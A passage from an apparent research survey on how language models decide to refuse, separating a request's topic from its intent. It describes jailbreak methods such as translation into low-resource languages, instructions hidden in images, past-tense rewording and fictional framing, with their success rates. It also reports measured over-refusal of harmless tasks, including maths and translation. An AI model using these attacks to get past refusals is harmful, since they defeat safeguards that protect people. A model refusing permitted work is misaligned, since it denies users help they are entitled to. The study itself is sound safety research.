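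Poor comprehension can also produce false successes. Broomfield and colleagues measured a success rate of 8.6% when they put the Welsh and Tamil instructions into images, but found that the models properly understood only 2.8% of these instructions. If both figures describe the same replies, the models hadn't properly understood the instructions in at least two-thirds of the "successes".

Nguyen and colleagues found this problem on a much larger scale. They translated 50 harmful requests into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, sent them to three small open models, and kept the best result from the four languages. Keyword matching, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, gave a success rate of 96.0%. The Qwen3 judge, which also scored how specific and convincing each reply was, gave 2.7%. They read the 50 final replies from one model, Vicuna, and found that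 31 only translated the request back into English, apparently because Vicuna had treated translation as the task. Keyword matching counts these replies as jailbreaks, although they contain only the user's own request.

*SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compares refusals in English and Somali, labels empty, off-topic or garbled replies "unclear". Without this third label, a model that can't read Somali would look either very safe or very unsafe, depending on the scoring rule.

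When a model gives a usable harmful answer in Welsh, we can't tell from refusal counts which step failed. This is one reason to test whether the model's internal directions for harmfulness and refusal carry over between languages.

Broomfield and colleagues propose a defence in which the model first restates a disguised prompt as a plain English instruction, without answering it. If the model refuses the restatement, the user gets that refusal. On two kinds of disguise that spread a request over several images, this cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 44% to 6%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 13% to 17%. GPT-4o wrote the restatements itself, so it could usually recover the request from the images and refuse it in plain English, but it didn't reliably do both when it responded directly to the disguised prompt.

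### A change of task

Keeping the topic but making the task harmless tests the split between topic and intent more directly. A model that responds to the combination should then answer, unlike one that refuses because of the topic.

Jordan (2026) ran this test as part of *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, a study of a persuasion technique in which someone makes a large request, is refused and then asks for less. Six commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, responded to 7,664 prompts from public test sets. Jordan selected cases where a model refused a prompt only some of the time and the user wanted something usable, such as instructions, code or a script. In 265 of these cases, a language model produced an acceptable rewrite that asked only for an explanation of the same topic. Jordan then sent each rewrite four times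 to the model that had sometimes refused the original. That model complied all four times in 263 of the 265 cases, or 257 if disagreements between the two judges count against the rewrite.

Some cases would have improved anyway, since a model that refuses a prompt half the time will occasionally answer it four times in a row. Jordan estimates that chance alone would have produced about 29 such cases.

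These models therefore don't refuse based on topic alone, at least for requests near the boundary. The result is weak evidence about clearly harmful requests, because this part of the study excluded the most harmful prompts and any that a model refused every time. It also doesn't establish that the models represent the combination of topic and task, since adding separate scores for each and refusing above a threshold could produce the same result.

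Jordan instead changed the purpose of the requests, testing only Claude Haiku 4.5. The model refused 74.8% of requests when the answer would benefit other people and 76.5% of matching requests when it would benefit the user. The difference is well within chance, although the data can't rule out an effect of several points in either direction. What the user asked for seems to have mattered far more than who would benefit.

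A model can respond differently to identical wording depending on what came earlier in the conversation. In Jordan's main experiment, Opus 5 answered a set of questions 29.3% of the time when they opened a conversation, but 65.8% of the time after a larger version of the same request, which it had usually declined. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. The questions asked for critical opinions about institutions, and most of the refusals were about not knowing the answer, so these results are a poor guide to how models handle dangerous requests. Still, a test that changes the task has to keep the earlier conversation the same.

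Translating or analysing sensitive text is a harder test, because the text may contain a task of its own. Suppose a user asks for a French translation of a question about making a poisonous gas. A model might refuse this harmless request because it mistakes the question for the user's task, or because it identifies the task correctly but objects to the topic. The refusal alone doesn't show which error occurred. Vicuna made the reverse of the first error, treating a request as text to translate.

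*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) uses this design on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, combining benign, alarming-but-safe and harmful texts with several tasks. Refusing to translate a harmful text or label its sentiment counts as an error. Refusing to rephrase one may be correct, since the result can still be a harmful instruction. The distinction between translating and rephrasing is doubtful, though, because translating a complete set of instructions, unlike translating a dangerous question, could give the user harmful information.

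The distinction between topic and intent also matters for people who work on online abuse. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) looks at requests to rewrite hate speech without the hate. It scores the toxicity of the text separately from the acceptability of the task, and counts a refusal as false whenever the task is acceptable, however toxic the text is.

*Translate, then Detect* (2025) describes a system that translates text into English so that a classifier can flag toxic content. Safety-trained models sometimes refused to translate the passages that the classifier was meant to flag. Fine-tuning Llama 3 on translation lowered the refusal rate in every language tested. The model may have learned to translate text regardless of its content, or the fine-tuning may have weakened its refusals in general. Distinguishing these explanations would require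 checking whether the fine-tuned model still refuses direct harmful requests.

### Who decides that two requests mean the same

In most of these experiments, a model does the rewriting, the judging or both. A sceptic could therefore argue that the rewriting changed a request's meaning and that the tested model responded sensibly to the change.

The past-tense study partly addresses this objection, because its judges compare each reply with the original request. A reply that provides what was originally requested is harmful even if the rewording changed the question's meaning. The measured success rate varied by judge. For GPT-4o, it was 88% under the GPT-4 judge, 65% under Llama-3 70B and 73% under a simple rule. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it ranged from 25% to 61%. The increase over direct requests was large under all three judges, so the effect is real, but its size is uncertain.

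Broomfield and colleagues set two conditions for treating inputs as equivalent. The inputs must be equally harmful, and they must either be linked by a clearly specified transformation, such as translation, or have similar *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that summarise a text's meaning. Similar embeddings are weak evidence that two inputs are equivalent. For example, "how to make a bomb" and "how to detect a bomb" probably have quite similar embeddings, although their intents differ.

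Judges also misgrade replies, in both directions. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the translation attacks had a success rate of 62.7% according to a fine-tuned classifier and 2.7% according to the Qwen3 judge. For a science-fiction framing, the rates were 0% from the classifier and 37.3% from the Qwen3 judge. After reading many of the apparent failures, OpenAI attributed most of the measured gap between the Claude 4 models and its own reasoning models to grading errors. In *SomaliBench Eval*, Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judge, declined to label 34 of 800 replies, which then had to be labelled by hand.

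Models can also disagree about the task. Jordan had pairs of models decide whether each prompt asked for something usable or only for an explanation. Two OpenAI models agreed on 92.0% of 2,490 prompts. A pair from different companies agreed on only 75.9% of the 399 borderline cases. Those cases were probably harder, but two models from one company may also agree more often because they make the same mistakes.

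The best safeguard is a control that rewords the prompt but keeps its meaning. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models refused more often when the prompt claimed legal authority, such as a lawyer's. A follow-up test reworded the claim while matching its length and style. Out of 200 requests, Llama refused 11 under one version and 12 under the other. Apertus went from 34 refusals to 57, so the wording had some effect, but both versions produced far more refusals than a prompt with no such claim.

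Jordan's experiment still lacks a control like this. It would mean rewriting the 265 prompts just as heavily, but keeping them as requests for something usable, and checking whether the refusals remained.

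## What happens when training data separate topic from intent

Testing a finished model shows which requests it refuses, but not which training examples taught it to refuse them. To find out, researchers have changed the training data so that topic and intent vary separately. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) built such data artificially for a small model. Each input paired a task with material to apply it to, much as "design" can go with "bicycle" or "bomb". The combination determined whether the model should do the task or output a special token representing refusal.

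These data are easier to classify than they look, because an additive model with a threshold could label every input correctly. Every task that was unsafe on the mostly safe material was also unsafe on the mostly unsafe material, so the data contained nothing like the diagonal pattern of the bomb and the smoke alarm.

### The harmless part of a harmful request

Xue and colleagues used GPT-4o to turn each harmful request in a training set into an ordinary one, called a refusal trigger. GPT-4o listed the harmless events in the request, then rewrote it to keep those events without the harm. If GPT-4o wouldn't answer its own rewrite, they repeated the step. For example, the filing cabinet burglary became a request to get documents out of the cabinet legally and securely.

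They fine-tuned models to refuse the original harmful requests and then asked the harmless rewrites. They also asked three looser versions. Level 1 keeps every object and event, level 2 may drop one, and level 3 may drop several. These are the refusal rates for Llama3-Uncensored, a version of Meta's Llama 3 that refuses very little to begin with:

| Harmless question | Before training | Harmful data only | Harmful and ordinary harmless data |
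|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal trigger | 3.63% | 100% | 71.37% |
| Level 1 | 3.23% | 100% | 70.56% |
| Level 2 | 3.21% | 99.60% | 64.26% |
| Level 3 | 2.01% | 96.39% | 45.38% |

The harmful-only column is weak evidence about triggers, because a model trained only on refusals can learn to refuse everything, and this one nearly did. The last column is more informative because that model had also learned to answer ordinary requests. It still refused most of the triggers, but refused less as the wording moved away from the harmful originals. This fits the additive prediction that a model will tend to refuse a harmless request because of the parts it shares with refused ones.

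Part of the decline may occur simply because vaguer questions sound less suspicious. When Xue and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 2, its refusal rate before any new training already fell from 22.18% for the triggers to 3.21% at level 3. After training on mixed data, the rates were 66.94% and 31.73%. Training therefore raised refusals at every level, but it didn't cause all of the decline between levels.

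### Matched harmless examples

If harmless phrases become triggers because they appear only in refused requests, the obvious remedy is to include them in answered requests too. Xue and colleagues made 248 harmless training examples from the triggers and compared them with about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. The harmful half of the training data stayed the same. These are the results for Llama3-Uncensored:

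| Test | Before training | 22,000 generic examples | 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless JailbreakBench questions refused | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| Everyday questions refused (Koala) | 5% | 57.22% | 21.11% |
| School maths problems refused (GSM8K) | 0% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
| Harmful SorryBench requests answered | 85.71% | 1.36% | 7.95% |
| Harmful JailbreakBench requests answered | 80% | 0% | 3% |

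The matched examples greatly reduced over-refusal but led to a few more harmful answers. The size of that increase depends on the training method. With reinforcement learning, matched data cut refusals of the harmless JailbreakBench questions from 67% to 18%, but raised the success rate of harmful requests on SorryBench from 8.22% to 25.33%. These figures all come from keyword matching, a crude measure.

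Xue and colleagues' results for ordinary fine-tuning don't support their claim that their method brings refusals below the level before training. Across two models and five sets of harmless questions, the refusal rate was higher after training than before in nine of the ten comparisons, and the tenth was a tie at zero. A model that refuses 56% of the harmless questions in a test still has a serious over-refusal problem.

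Xue and colleagues attribute the large gains on technical tests to words such as "inject" and "drop", which are alarming in some settings and routine in database work. That could explain the gains on database questions, but it hardly explains the maths row, which covers school arithmetic. The model trained on generic examples had probably become much more likely to refuse any request, so some of the benefit of matched data may have little to do with topic and intent.

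A second comparison avoids the difference between 248 and 22,000 examples. Xue and colleagues built the harmless training data from the looser level 2 and level 3 rewordings instead of the triggers. Refusals of everyday questions rose from 21.11% to 54.56% with level 2 and 60.34% with level 3, about as high as with Alpaca. Level 2 can drop only a single object, event or action from the request, yet most of the benefit disappeared. The model seems to have learned largely from the particular objects and events in the examples, because a model that had learned which tasks are harmful should have kept more of that benefit.

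### Pairs on a single topic

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, used pairs of requests that differ only in intent. They wanted Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political propaganda and targeted manipulation but keep answering factual questions about the same political topics.

Training on refusals alone raised the refusal rate for the manipulative requests from 9.47% to 84.75%. It also affected requests far outside politics. Unsafe answers on three general safety tests fell from an average of 26.26% to 0.14%, but refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, rose from 2% to 74%.

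López-Ávila and colleagues then had a model turn each harmful training request into two new ones on the same topic, a harmful paraphrase to refuse and a harmless counterpart to answer. They tested the result on 1,539 new pairs:

| | Without pair data | With pair data |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 91.88% | 87.72% |
| Harmless counterparts refused | 32.94% | 4.16% |
| Difference | 58.94 points | 83.56 points |

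Because the two sides of a pair share a topic, a model that refused by topic alone would score near zero on the last row. This model scored well above zero even without the pair data, and adding the pairs widened the gap considerably. López-Ávila and colleagues acknowledge that the training sets they compared weren't perfectly matched, so other differences may account for some of the change.

One such difference is who wrote the answers. In a separate comparison, another model's answers to harmless training requests were replaced with Qwen3-8B's own answers to requests from the same source. XSTest refusals fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, although neither the topics nor the intents had changed.

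### Teaching a model to refuse rivers

Llama and Qwen models had already learned about bombs and propaganda before this training starts, so it is hard to tell what the new examples taught them. *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques* (Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi, 2025) avoids this problem by teaching models to refuse harmless topics, such as rivers. Its benchmark, SELECT, takes its topics from YAGO, a large database that records facts such as "the Nile is a river" and "a river is a body of water". A model that has learned to refuse questions about rivers should also refuse questions about the Nile, but should still answer questions about oceans or bodies of water in general.

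SELECT has 394 single concepts and 156 combinations, such as drinking alcohol in parks or dumping plastics in rivers. For each concept, Vasisht and colleagues fine-tuned a model on refusals for that concept and ordinary answers to questions outside it, with five answers for every refusal. Averaged over four open models, the results were:

| | Single concepts | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on the concept refused | 86.7% | 82.9% |
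| Questions on narrower concepts refused | 79.4% | 90.4% |
| Questions on broader or neighbouring concepts answered | 69.2% | 47.7% |

Refusal spread well from a concept to narrower ones, such as from rivers to the Nile. The test makes fine-tuning look better at this than it is, because the training data included 20 questions on narrower concepts alongside 20 on the concept itself. Refusal also wrongly spread to almost a third of the questions about broader and neighbouring concepts.

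The models did worse on combinations than on single concepts. After learning to refuse one combination, they refused more than half of the questions about its neighbours. For example, a model that learns to refuse questions about bodies of water in England should still answer questions about bodies of water in Africa. An additive model would struggle with this because each refusal raises the scores of both "bodies of water" and "England". But fine-tuning can't be the only cause. GPT-4o, which received only instructions and a few worked examples, answered 94.6% of the broader and neighbouring questions for single concepts and 75.5% for combinations.

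SELECT's combinations vary the things and places in a request more than the task, so they don't directly test "make" against "detect". They do show that current methods have trouble limiting a refusal to a combination, even when no part of it is dangerous.

Gaps in the models' knowledge explain only some of the failures to generalize. Vasisht and colleagues asked the models whether each narrower concept belonged to the broader one. For most models and methods, the answer was wrong in only about 35% of the cases where refusal had not generalized to the narrower concept. In the other cases, a model trained to refuse questions about rivers could correctly identify the Nile as a river and still answer a question about it.

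They also tried ten known jailbreaks on 30 concepts and counted the worst result. The refusal rate of the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 fell from about 80% to 0.3%. This is hard to reconcile with any account that attributes jailbreaks to a failure to combine topic with intent, because the jailbreaks defeated even a rule against discussing rivers, which depends on the topic alone.

### Naming what is harmful

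Developers can also change the replies instead of the requests, as OpenAI does on a larger scale in its safe-completion training. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned four models on the same 256 harmful requests with different explanations of why each request is unacceptable. For a request about making counterfeit money, the generic explanation is that "this kind of behavior" is illegal, while the request-specific one is that counterfeiting money is illegal. Neither contains a stock apology. Each training set also included 1,024 ordinary instructions with answers.

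Kim and Kim tested the models on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as where to shoot a good photo, and on two sets of harmful requests. Each cell gives the share that the model answered, first after generic explanations and then after specific ones:

| Model | Harmless questions | Harmful, AdvBench | Harmful, MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63% → 75% | 3% → 4% | 2% → 5% |
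| Mistral-7B | 75% → 84% | 4% → 6% | 3% → 8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58% → 73% | 1% → 2% | 2% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% → 76% | 2% → 3% | 5% → 6% |

Naming the harm helped every model by 9 to 15 percentage points, but it also made each slightly more likely to answer harmful requests. When GPT-5.1 rather than a Llama model judged the replies, the increase in answers to harmful requests was at most two points.

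The simple kernel theory doesn't explain this result, because it predicts no difference between two training sets that contain the same requests with the same labels. One possible explanation is that a model can't predict a specific reason without working out what the request asks for, which makes it attend to the task. Another is that the specific reasons repeat words from the request, which a model can learn to copy without understanding why the request is harmful.

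The harmless questions don't establish whether a model can separate topic from intent, because many of them use a violent word in an innocent sense, such as "shoot" for taking a photo. A model can pass these by understanding the word, without having to judge a request that combines a dangerous topic with a safe task.

Kim and Kim also found that stock phrases encourage over-refusal. Adding a stock refusal to the explanations cut the share of harmless XSTest questions that Llama answered from 71% to 39%. Opening the explanations with "Thank you for asking!" cut it to 44%, although the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. With a fixed opening, a crude cue such as a violent word may determine how the model begins its response, before it has made much use of the rest of the request.

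To test for such cues, they chose five words (drug, kill, money, steal and shoot) and trained a separate model for each. In each training set, only the replies to requests containing the chosen word (roughly 51) began with a stock refusal. The effect was clearest for "shoot". The model trained with "shoot" refusals answered 72% of harmless questions containing that word, while the other models answered 88% to 90%.

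Most of the drop in answers to harmless "money" questions wasn't specific to training on that word. The model trained with "money" refusals answered 36% of these questions, compared with 60% for a model with no stock refusals. But the other four models also dropped, to 42%, so only six points, or three questions out of 50, are specific to the word. Kim and Kim describe performance on the non-targeted words as comparable, but that isn't true of "money".

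### Stating the intent before the label

A model can also learn to write down the intent before judging it. *Paved with True Intents* tests this on safety classifiers, models that label prompts as harmful or safe but don't answer them. Annotators wrote a one-sentence intent and a harm label for each of 1,275 prompts that were difficult for an earlier classifier. Their instructions were to describe the information or output the user wanted, without describing the framing that disguised the request or guessing at motives beyond the text. "Intent" here therefore mostly means the topic and task without the framing, and includes purpose only where the prompt reveals it.

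The scores are F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts that a classifier catches with the share of its "harmful" labels that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.668 after fine-tuning to give only a label and 0.750 after fine-tuning to state the intent first. Without fine-tuning, asking for the intent raised the score from 0.631 to 0.670. The same two validation sets were also used to choose the learning rates, so both fine-tuned scores are probably a little high, but the gap between them is large.

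The evidence from distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's written reasoning, is much weaker. Students learned from reasoning with no stated intent, with an intent written by the teacher, or with one written by a person. In 9 of 12 teacher-student pairs, one of the two intent versions performed best. But if all three versions were equally good, an intent version would perform best in 8 of the 12 pairs on average.

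For the best pair, replacing the original dataset's harm labels with the annotators' labels raised the average score from 0.800 to 0.811, and adding human-written intents raised it further to 0.822. Better labels therefore helped as much as intents did.

The highest score, 0.836, came from a classifier trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for stating an intent that matched the one humans gave. Without that reward, the score was 0.818. Both classifiers stated an intent before the label, so this comparison measures the value of getting the intent right, not of stating one.

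On two of the test sets, about two-thirds of the fine-tuned classifier's errors were harmful prompts that it labelled safe, often after accepting the disguise and stating an innocent intent. These are recognition failures. Some over-refusals look like combination failures, because the classifier stated the innocent intent correctly but still labelled the prompt harmful, apparently because of an alarming word.

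Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, use a similar step in models that reply to users. They train the model to list any unsafe concepts in a request before responding, and report that this makes jailbreaks less successful. In their main example, though, the unsafe concept is "evading law enforcement", which already contains both a topic and a task, so the model learns to name a harmful combination rather than work out the harm from separate parts.

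### Finer surface cues

Matched examples clearly change behaviour, but this would happen whether a model learns to combine topic with intent or only learns a more detailed list of phrases. In the filing cabinet example, the harmless version contains the words "legally and securely", which few office workers would type. A model could learn to answer when such words appear and refuse when they don't. The pairs about politics carry a similar risk. The test pairs came from different starting requests than the training pairs, but the same method generated both, so any telltale phrasing could appear in both.

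Memorization alone can't explain the results, because the 248 matched examples reduced refusals on test sets that Xue and colleagues had chosen not to overlap with the training data. But the sharp loss of benefit at level 2 and the effect of the single word "shoot" both suggest that much of what these models learn stays close to the wording of their examples.

A better experiment would cross many topics with many tasks, leave whole combinations out of the training data, and have people write the test questions without seeing that data. It would also need diagonal cases like the bomb and the smoke alarm, to rule out simple addition.

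## Can topic, task and harmfulness be read from activations?

A model's activations might show whether it combines topic with task or relies on a list of phrases, even if its refusals can't. Researchers use probes to look for the difference. But like a model, a probe learns from examples, so it can pick up accidental cues in its training data.

### What a probe learns from two collections of prompts

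Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) give the strongest warning about such cues in *False Sense of Security*. They recorded the last layer's activation at the final token of each prompt, then trained classifiers on these activations to separate a collection of harmful prompts from a collection of ordinary ones. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same two collections.

The probes did far worse on other collections. One probe for Llama-3.1-8B, trained on harmful BeaverTails questions and ordinary Alpaca instructions, scored 99.5% on familiar data but caught only 41.7% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 29.0% of those in HarmBench. With a different set of harmful training questions, those figures fell to 15.2% and 7.5%. Larger models didn't help. The equivalent probe for the 70-billion-parameter Llama caught less than 1% of the harmful requests in either collection.

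A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data, usually scoring above 95%. High accuracy on familiar data is therefore no evidence that a probe detects anything beyond vocabulary.

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o "clean" the harmful requests by swapping the dangerous words for harmless ones and leaving the sentence alone. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned requests, changing the sentence pattern but keeping the harmless meaning. These are the shares of AdvBench requests that the probes labelled correctly, where "correctly" means harmful in the first column and harmless in the other two:

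| Model | Original | Cleaned | Cleaned and paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The Llama probe labelled about four in five of the cleaned requests malicious. In terms of the bomb and candle table, its label depended on the phrase "how to make" and not on what the user wanted to make. Vocabulary also affected the probes, which flagged 40–80% of the harmless XSTest questions that use alarming words.

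The experiment has two weaknesses. First, Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o to choose replacements that look or sound like the original words, and their example turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes". Some cleaned requests were probably strange enough to confuse any classifier. Second, they paraphrased only the harmless versions. A probe that labels every unfamiliar sentence harmless would recover just as well in the last column, and the low catch rates on new collections suggest that these probes tend to do this. Paraphrasing the harmful originals would have tested for it.

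### Two corners of the table

The training data explain much of the failure. AdvBench and Alpaca differ in topic, task and sentence pattern all at once, which is like training on make-bomb and detect-candle and leaving out the other two cells. For an additive classifier, with +1 for harmful and −1 for harmless, the training data require only that

- make + bomb = 1
- detect + candle = −1.

Subtracting the detect-candle score from the make-bomb score gives (make − detect) + (bomb − candle) = 2. If the whole difference comes from the task, make-candle scores 1 and the classifier flags requests about making candles. If it all comes from the topic, detect-bomb scores 1 and the classifier flags airport screeners' requests about detecting bombs. Both solutions fit the training data perfectly, and a probe will tend to use whichever difference is larger in the activations.

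The results of Wang and colleagues therefore show what their probes learned, not everything the models represent. A model could have a good signal for harmfulness even if a probe could classify the prompts without it. Wang and colleagues make a similar point by asking the models directly whether each prompt was safe. Llama-3.1-8B correctly classified 99.8% of AdvBench and all of Alpaca. But this test used the original collections instead of the cleaned requests, so a model that judged by sentence pattern could also have passed.

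### Rankings and thresholds

Part of the collapse may come from the score threshold above which a probe flags a prompt as harmful. If every score drops on a new collection, the probe can miss most harmful prompts even if it still ranks them above the harmless ones. AUROC measures only the ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

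Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, got much better results by this measure. A direction learned from 100 AdvBench requests and 100 Alpaca instructions reached an average AUROC of 0.982 across 12 small models. The test prompts came from three collections not used in training, including XSTest's alarming but harmless questions, and from more of AdvBench and Alpaca, which somewhat inflates the average. With a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, the direction caught 79.7% of harmful ones.

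Llorente-Saguer first had to remove the punctuation at the end of every prompt. AdvBench requests all end in a full stop and Alpaca instructions mostly don't, so a classifier that checked only the last character could have separated the two almost perfectly.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) shows both problems. It trained probes for four models on XSTest and tested them on OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark that other authors wrote using a different method. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19–34% of the toxic ones in OR-Bench. The probes also ranked prompts less accurately, with AUROCs between 0.669 and 0.840, compared with 0.640 for a text-only classifier. At their default threshold, they flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions but 29–42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, so a badly placed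 threshold can't be the whole explanation.

Many different directions in a model's activations can apparently separate harmful from harmless prompts, so the one a probe finds may not be *the* harmfulness direction. Llorente-Saguer derived directions from the same layer of the same models in two ways, once from the final token and once from the largest value of each coordinate over all the tokens in the prompt. Both directions separated the prompts well, but they were about 73° apart, where 90° would mean they had nothing in common.

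*Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) adds a classification question to the input before reading the activations, and reports that the resulting probes transfer better to new data, even when the question contains no vocabulary about attacks. The paper doesn't claim that the probes read true harmfulness. One drawback of adding the question is that the probes then measure what the model computes when asked to classify a prompt, which may differ from what it computes when it simply answers.

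The choice of harmless examples also affects conclusions about how well probes transfer between languages. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) trained probes on English activations from two models and applied them, unchanged, to other languages. When the harmless prompts resembled the harmful ones, the probes did worse in languages with less training text. Harmless prompts that were easy to tell apart from harmful ones hid this decline. A probe that appears to work in such a language may therefore only be separating dangerous topics from ordinary ones.

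### Separating the goal from its framing

These probes all look for harm as a whole. Farzam and colleagues made the most direct attempt to pull a request apart inside a model, although they separate its goal from its framing and not its topic from its task. They write a prompt as a function, S(goal, framing), and suppose that the model weighs several considerations, such as helpfulness and danger. The goal fixes a payoff for each consideration, which is its reward minus its penalty. The framing decides how much each consideration counts. The model complies if

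w₁(framing) × payoff₁(goal) + … + wₖ(framing) × payoffₖ(goal) > U,

where U is a threshold that the model learned in training.

Suppose a request scores +3 for helpfulness and −5 for danger, and U is zero. With equal weights of 1, the total is −2 and the model refuses. A story that doubles the weight of helpfulness raises the total to 6 − 5 = 1, and the model complies even though the goal is as dangerous as before.

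Under this rule, the effect of a framing depends on the goal, whereas in the additive model a story adds the same amount to every request. Either model could explain why the past-tense attack worked nearly every time on hacking but less often on harassment. The additive model would produce this pattern if harassment requests started further from the threshold. Farzam and colleagues use the rule to motivate their method and don't estimate its weights or payoffs.

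Their dataset, GoalFrameBench, comes closer to a crossed design than the data for any probe so far. They started from existing jailbreaks and harmless prompts and had GPT-4.1 rewrite them, changing either the goal or the framing while keeping the other. Including a plain version of each goal, the dataset contains 6,269 prompts, which form 86,824 pairs that share a goal and 89,419 pairs that share a framing.

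They then trained a small add-on module while leaving the language model unchanged. The module has two "heads", small neural networks that each read the same activation. One produces a goal vector g and the other a framing vector f. A further network tries to rebuild the original activation from g and f together. Training reduces

loss = contrastive loss + λ₁ × average of (g · f)² + λ₂ × reconstruction error.

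The contrastive loss does most of the separating. For two prompts with the same goal, whose goal vectors have similarity s, it is

−log [ exp(s/τ) / (exp(s/τ) + sum of exp(s′/τ)) ],

where the s′ are similarities to prompts with other goals and τ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences. The loss is small when prompts that share a goal have similar goal vectors and prompts with different goals don't. The framing vectors get a matching loss. The (g · f)² term penalises overlap between the two vectors, and the reconstruction term stops the module from throwing information away.

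### How well the separation worked

Farzam and colleagues measured the share of each vector's variation that the goal and the framing account for. For Llama-3-8B, the shares were:

| | Goal vector | Framing vector |
|---|---|---|
| Variation due to goal | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Variation due to framing | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Each vector is tied more closely to its own part of the prompt, and the other models show the same pattern. For the framing vector, however, the difference is small (0.22 versus 0.18).

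Part of these shares could be due to chance, because even random labels account for some of the variation when there are many categories. The number of plain prompts implies 983 goals, and random goal labels on all 6,269 prompts would give a share of about 982/6,268, or 0.16. If the figures cover the whole set and aren't corrected for this, the framing vector may hold much less information about the goal than 0.18 suggests. The chance level for framing depends on the number of framings, so the two rows aren't directly comparable.

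A bigger problem is that the module was trained to separate goal from framing. Its heads are two-layer neural networks, which can compute this separation even if the language model never does. The module's success shows that the activations contain enough information to tell goals and framings apart, but not that the model uses the two separately. Even a clean separation of goal from framing wouldn't separate "make" from "bomb", because both belong to the goal.

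Farzam and colleagues argue that complete independence between the goal and framing vectors is neither attainable nor desirable, so they don't aim for it. If goal and framing were fully independent, any goal could be combined with any framing to make a coherent prompt, which isn't true of real prompts. Forcing the vectors further apart could also erase signals about how goal and framing interact, which a safety system may need. The coherence argument is weaker for topic and task, because "make", "detect", "transport" and "describe the history of" all make sense with both bombs and candles.

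They also built a jailbreak detector from the framing vectors. It learns what harmless framings look like from about 1,200 prompts and flags framings that look unusual, with a threshold that would flag about 5% of those harmless prompts. One version, which used some harmful examples to choose which layer to read, was 74–94% accurate on GoalFrameBench across eight models, compared with 59–75% for JBShield, an earlier detector that also reads activations. A simpler version that always reads the last layer did better than the first on Llama-3-8B (82% against 76%) but was only 58% accurate on Llama-2-7B, compared with 73% for JBShield.

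Because the detector uses only framing, it can work on goals it wasn't trained on, but it can't distinguish harmful goals from harmless ones. It might well flag a novelist's innocent question inside an elaborate story, and it would probably miss a harmful request made in plain words.

The goal and framing signals were strongest at different layers, which Farzam and colleagues take as a sign that models process them through distinct pathways. But they trained a new module for each layer, so the difference could also reflect how well each training run went. They suspect that training problems at some layers of Llama 3 and Mistral explain why choosing a layer didn't help on those models.

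### Reading the task

A probe can identify a prompt's task from activations, but it may be relying on the prompt's wording. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B identified which of five tasks a prompt contained with 80% accuracy at the first layer and 99% by the sixth, compared with 20% for guessing. The requests for each task began in much the same way, so the probe could have succeeded by recognising an opening phrase, as the paper acknowledges. The paper also warns about another probe, which distinguished correct refusals from over-refusals almost perfectly from the first layer. The prompts for those two groups came from different collections, so the probe may have picked up on differences between the collections.

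Its more interesting result is that the direction for over-refusal differed between tasks, while the direction for refusing harmful requests was much the same throughout. The study calculated the over-refusal direction for each harmless task by subtracting the average activation of answered prompts from that of wrongly refused ones. If alarming words pushed a model towards refusal in the same way whatever the task, these directions should match. The differences would count against a purely additive account, because they would mean that the effect of alarming content depends on the task.

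The evidence is limited, though, because the main comparison uses only 28 over-refusals in translation and 20 in sentiment analysis. The other two harmless tasks produced none. Two averages over so few examples can point in different directions by chance in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A larger set of 3,725 prompts and twelve tasks again gave different directions for different tasks.

Removing one shared refusal direction cut over-refusals from 55% to 25%, but it also cut correct refusals from 65% to 20%. A correction tailored to each task eliminated over-refusals and reduced correct refusals to 30%. The tailored correction did better on both measures, but a model that refuses only 30% of harmful requests is not safe.

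### Different harms, different directions

Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, used a simple control for this kind of chance difference. They looked for two kinds of danger in records of AI agents at work. Harmful content appears directly in a request or an action, while unsafe tool use depends on the situation, as when an agent pays an invoice that the user only asked it to review. For each kind, they found a direction by comparing matched pairs of safe and unsafe records.

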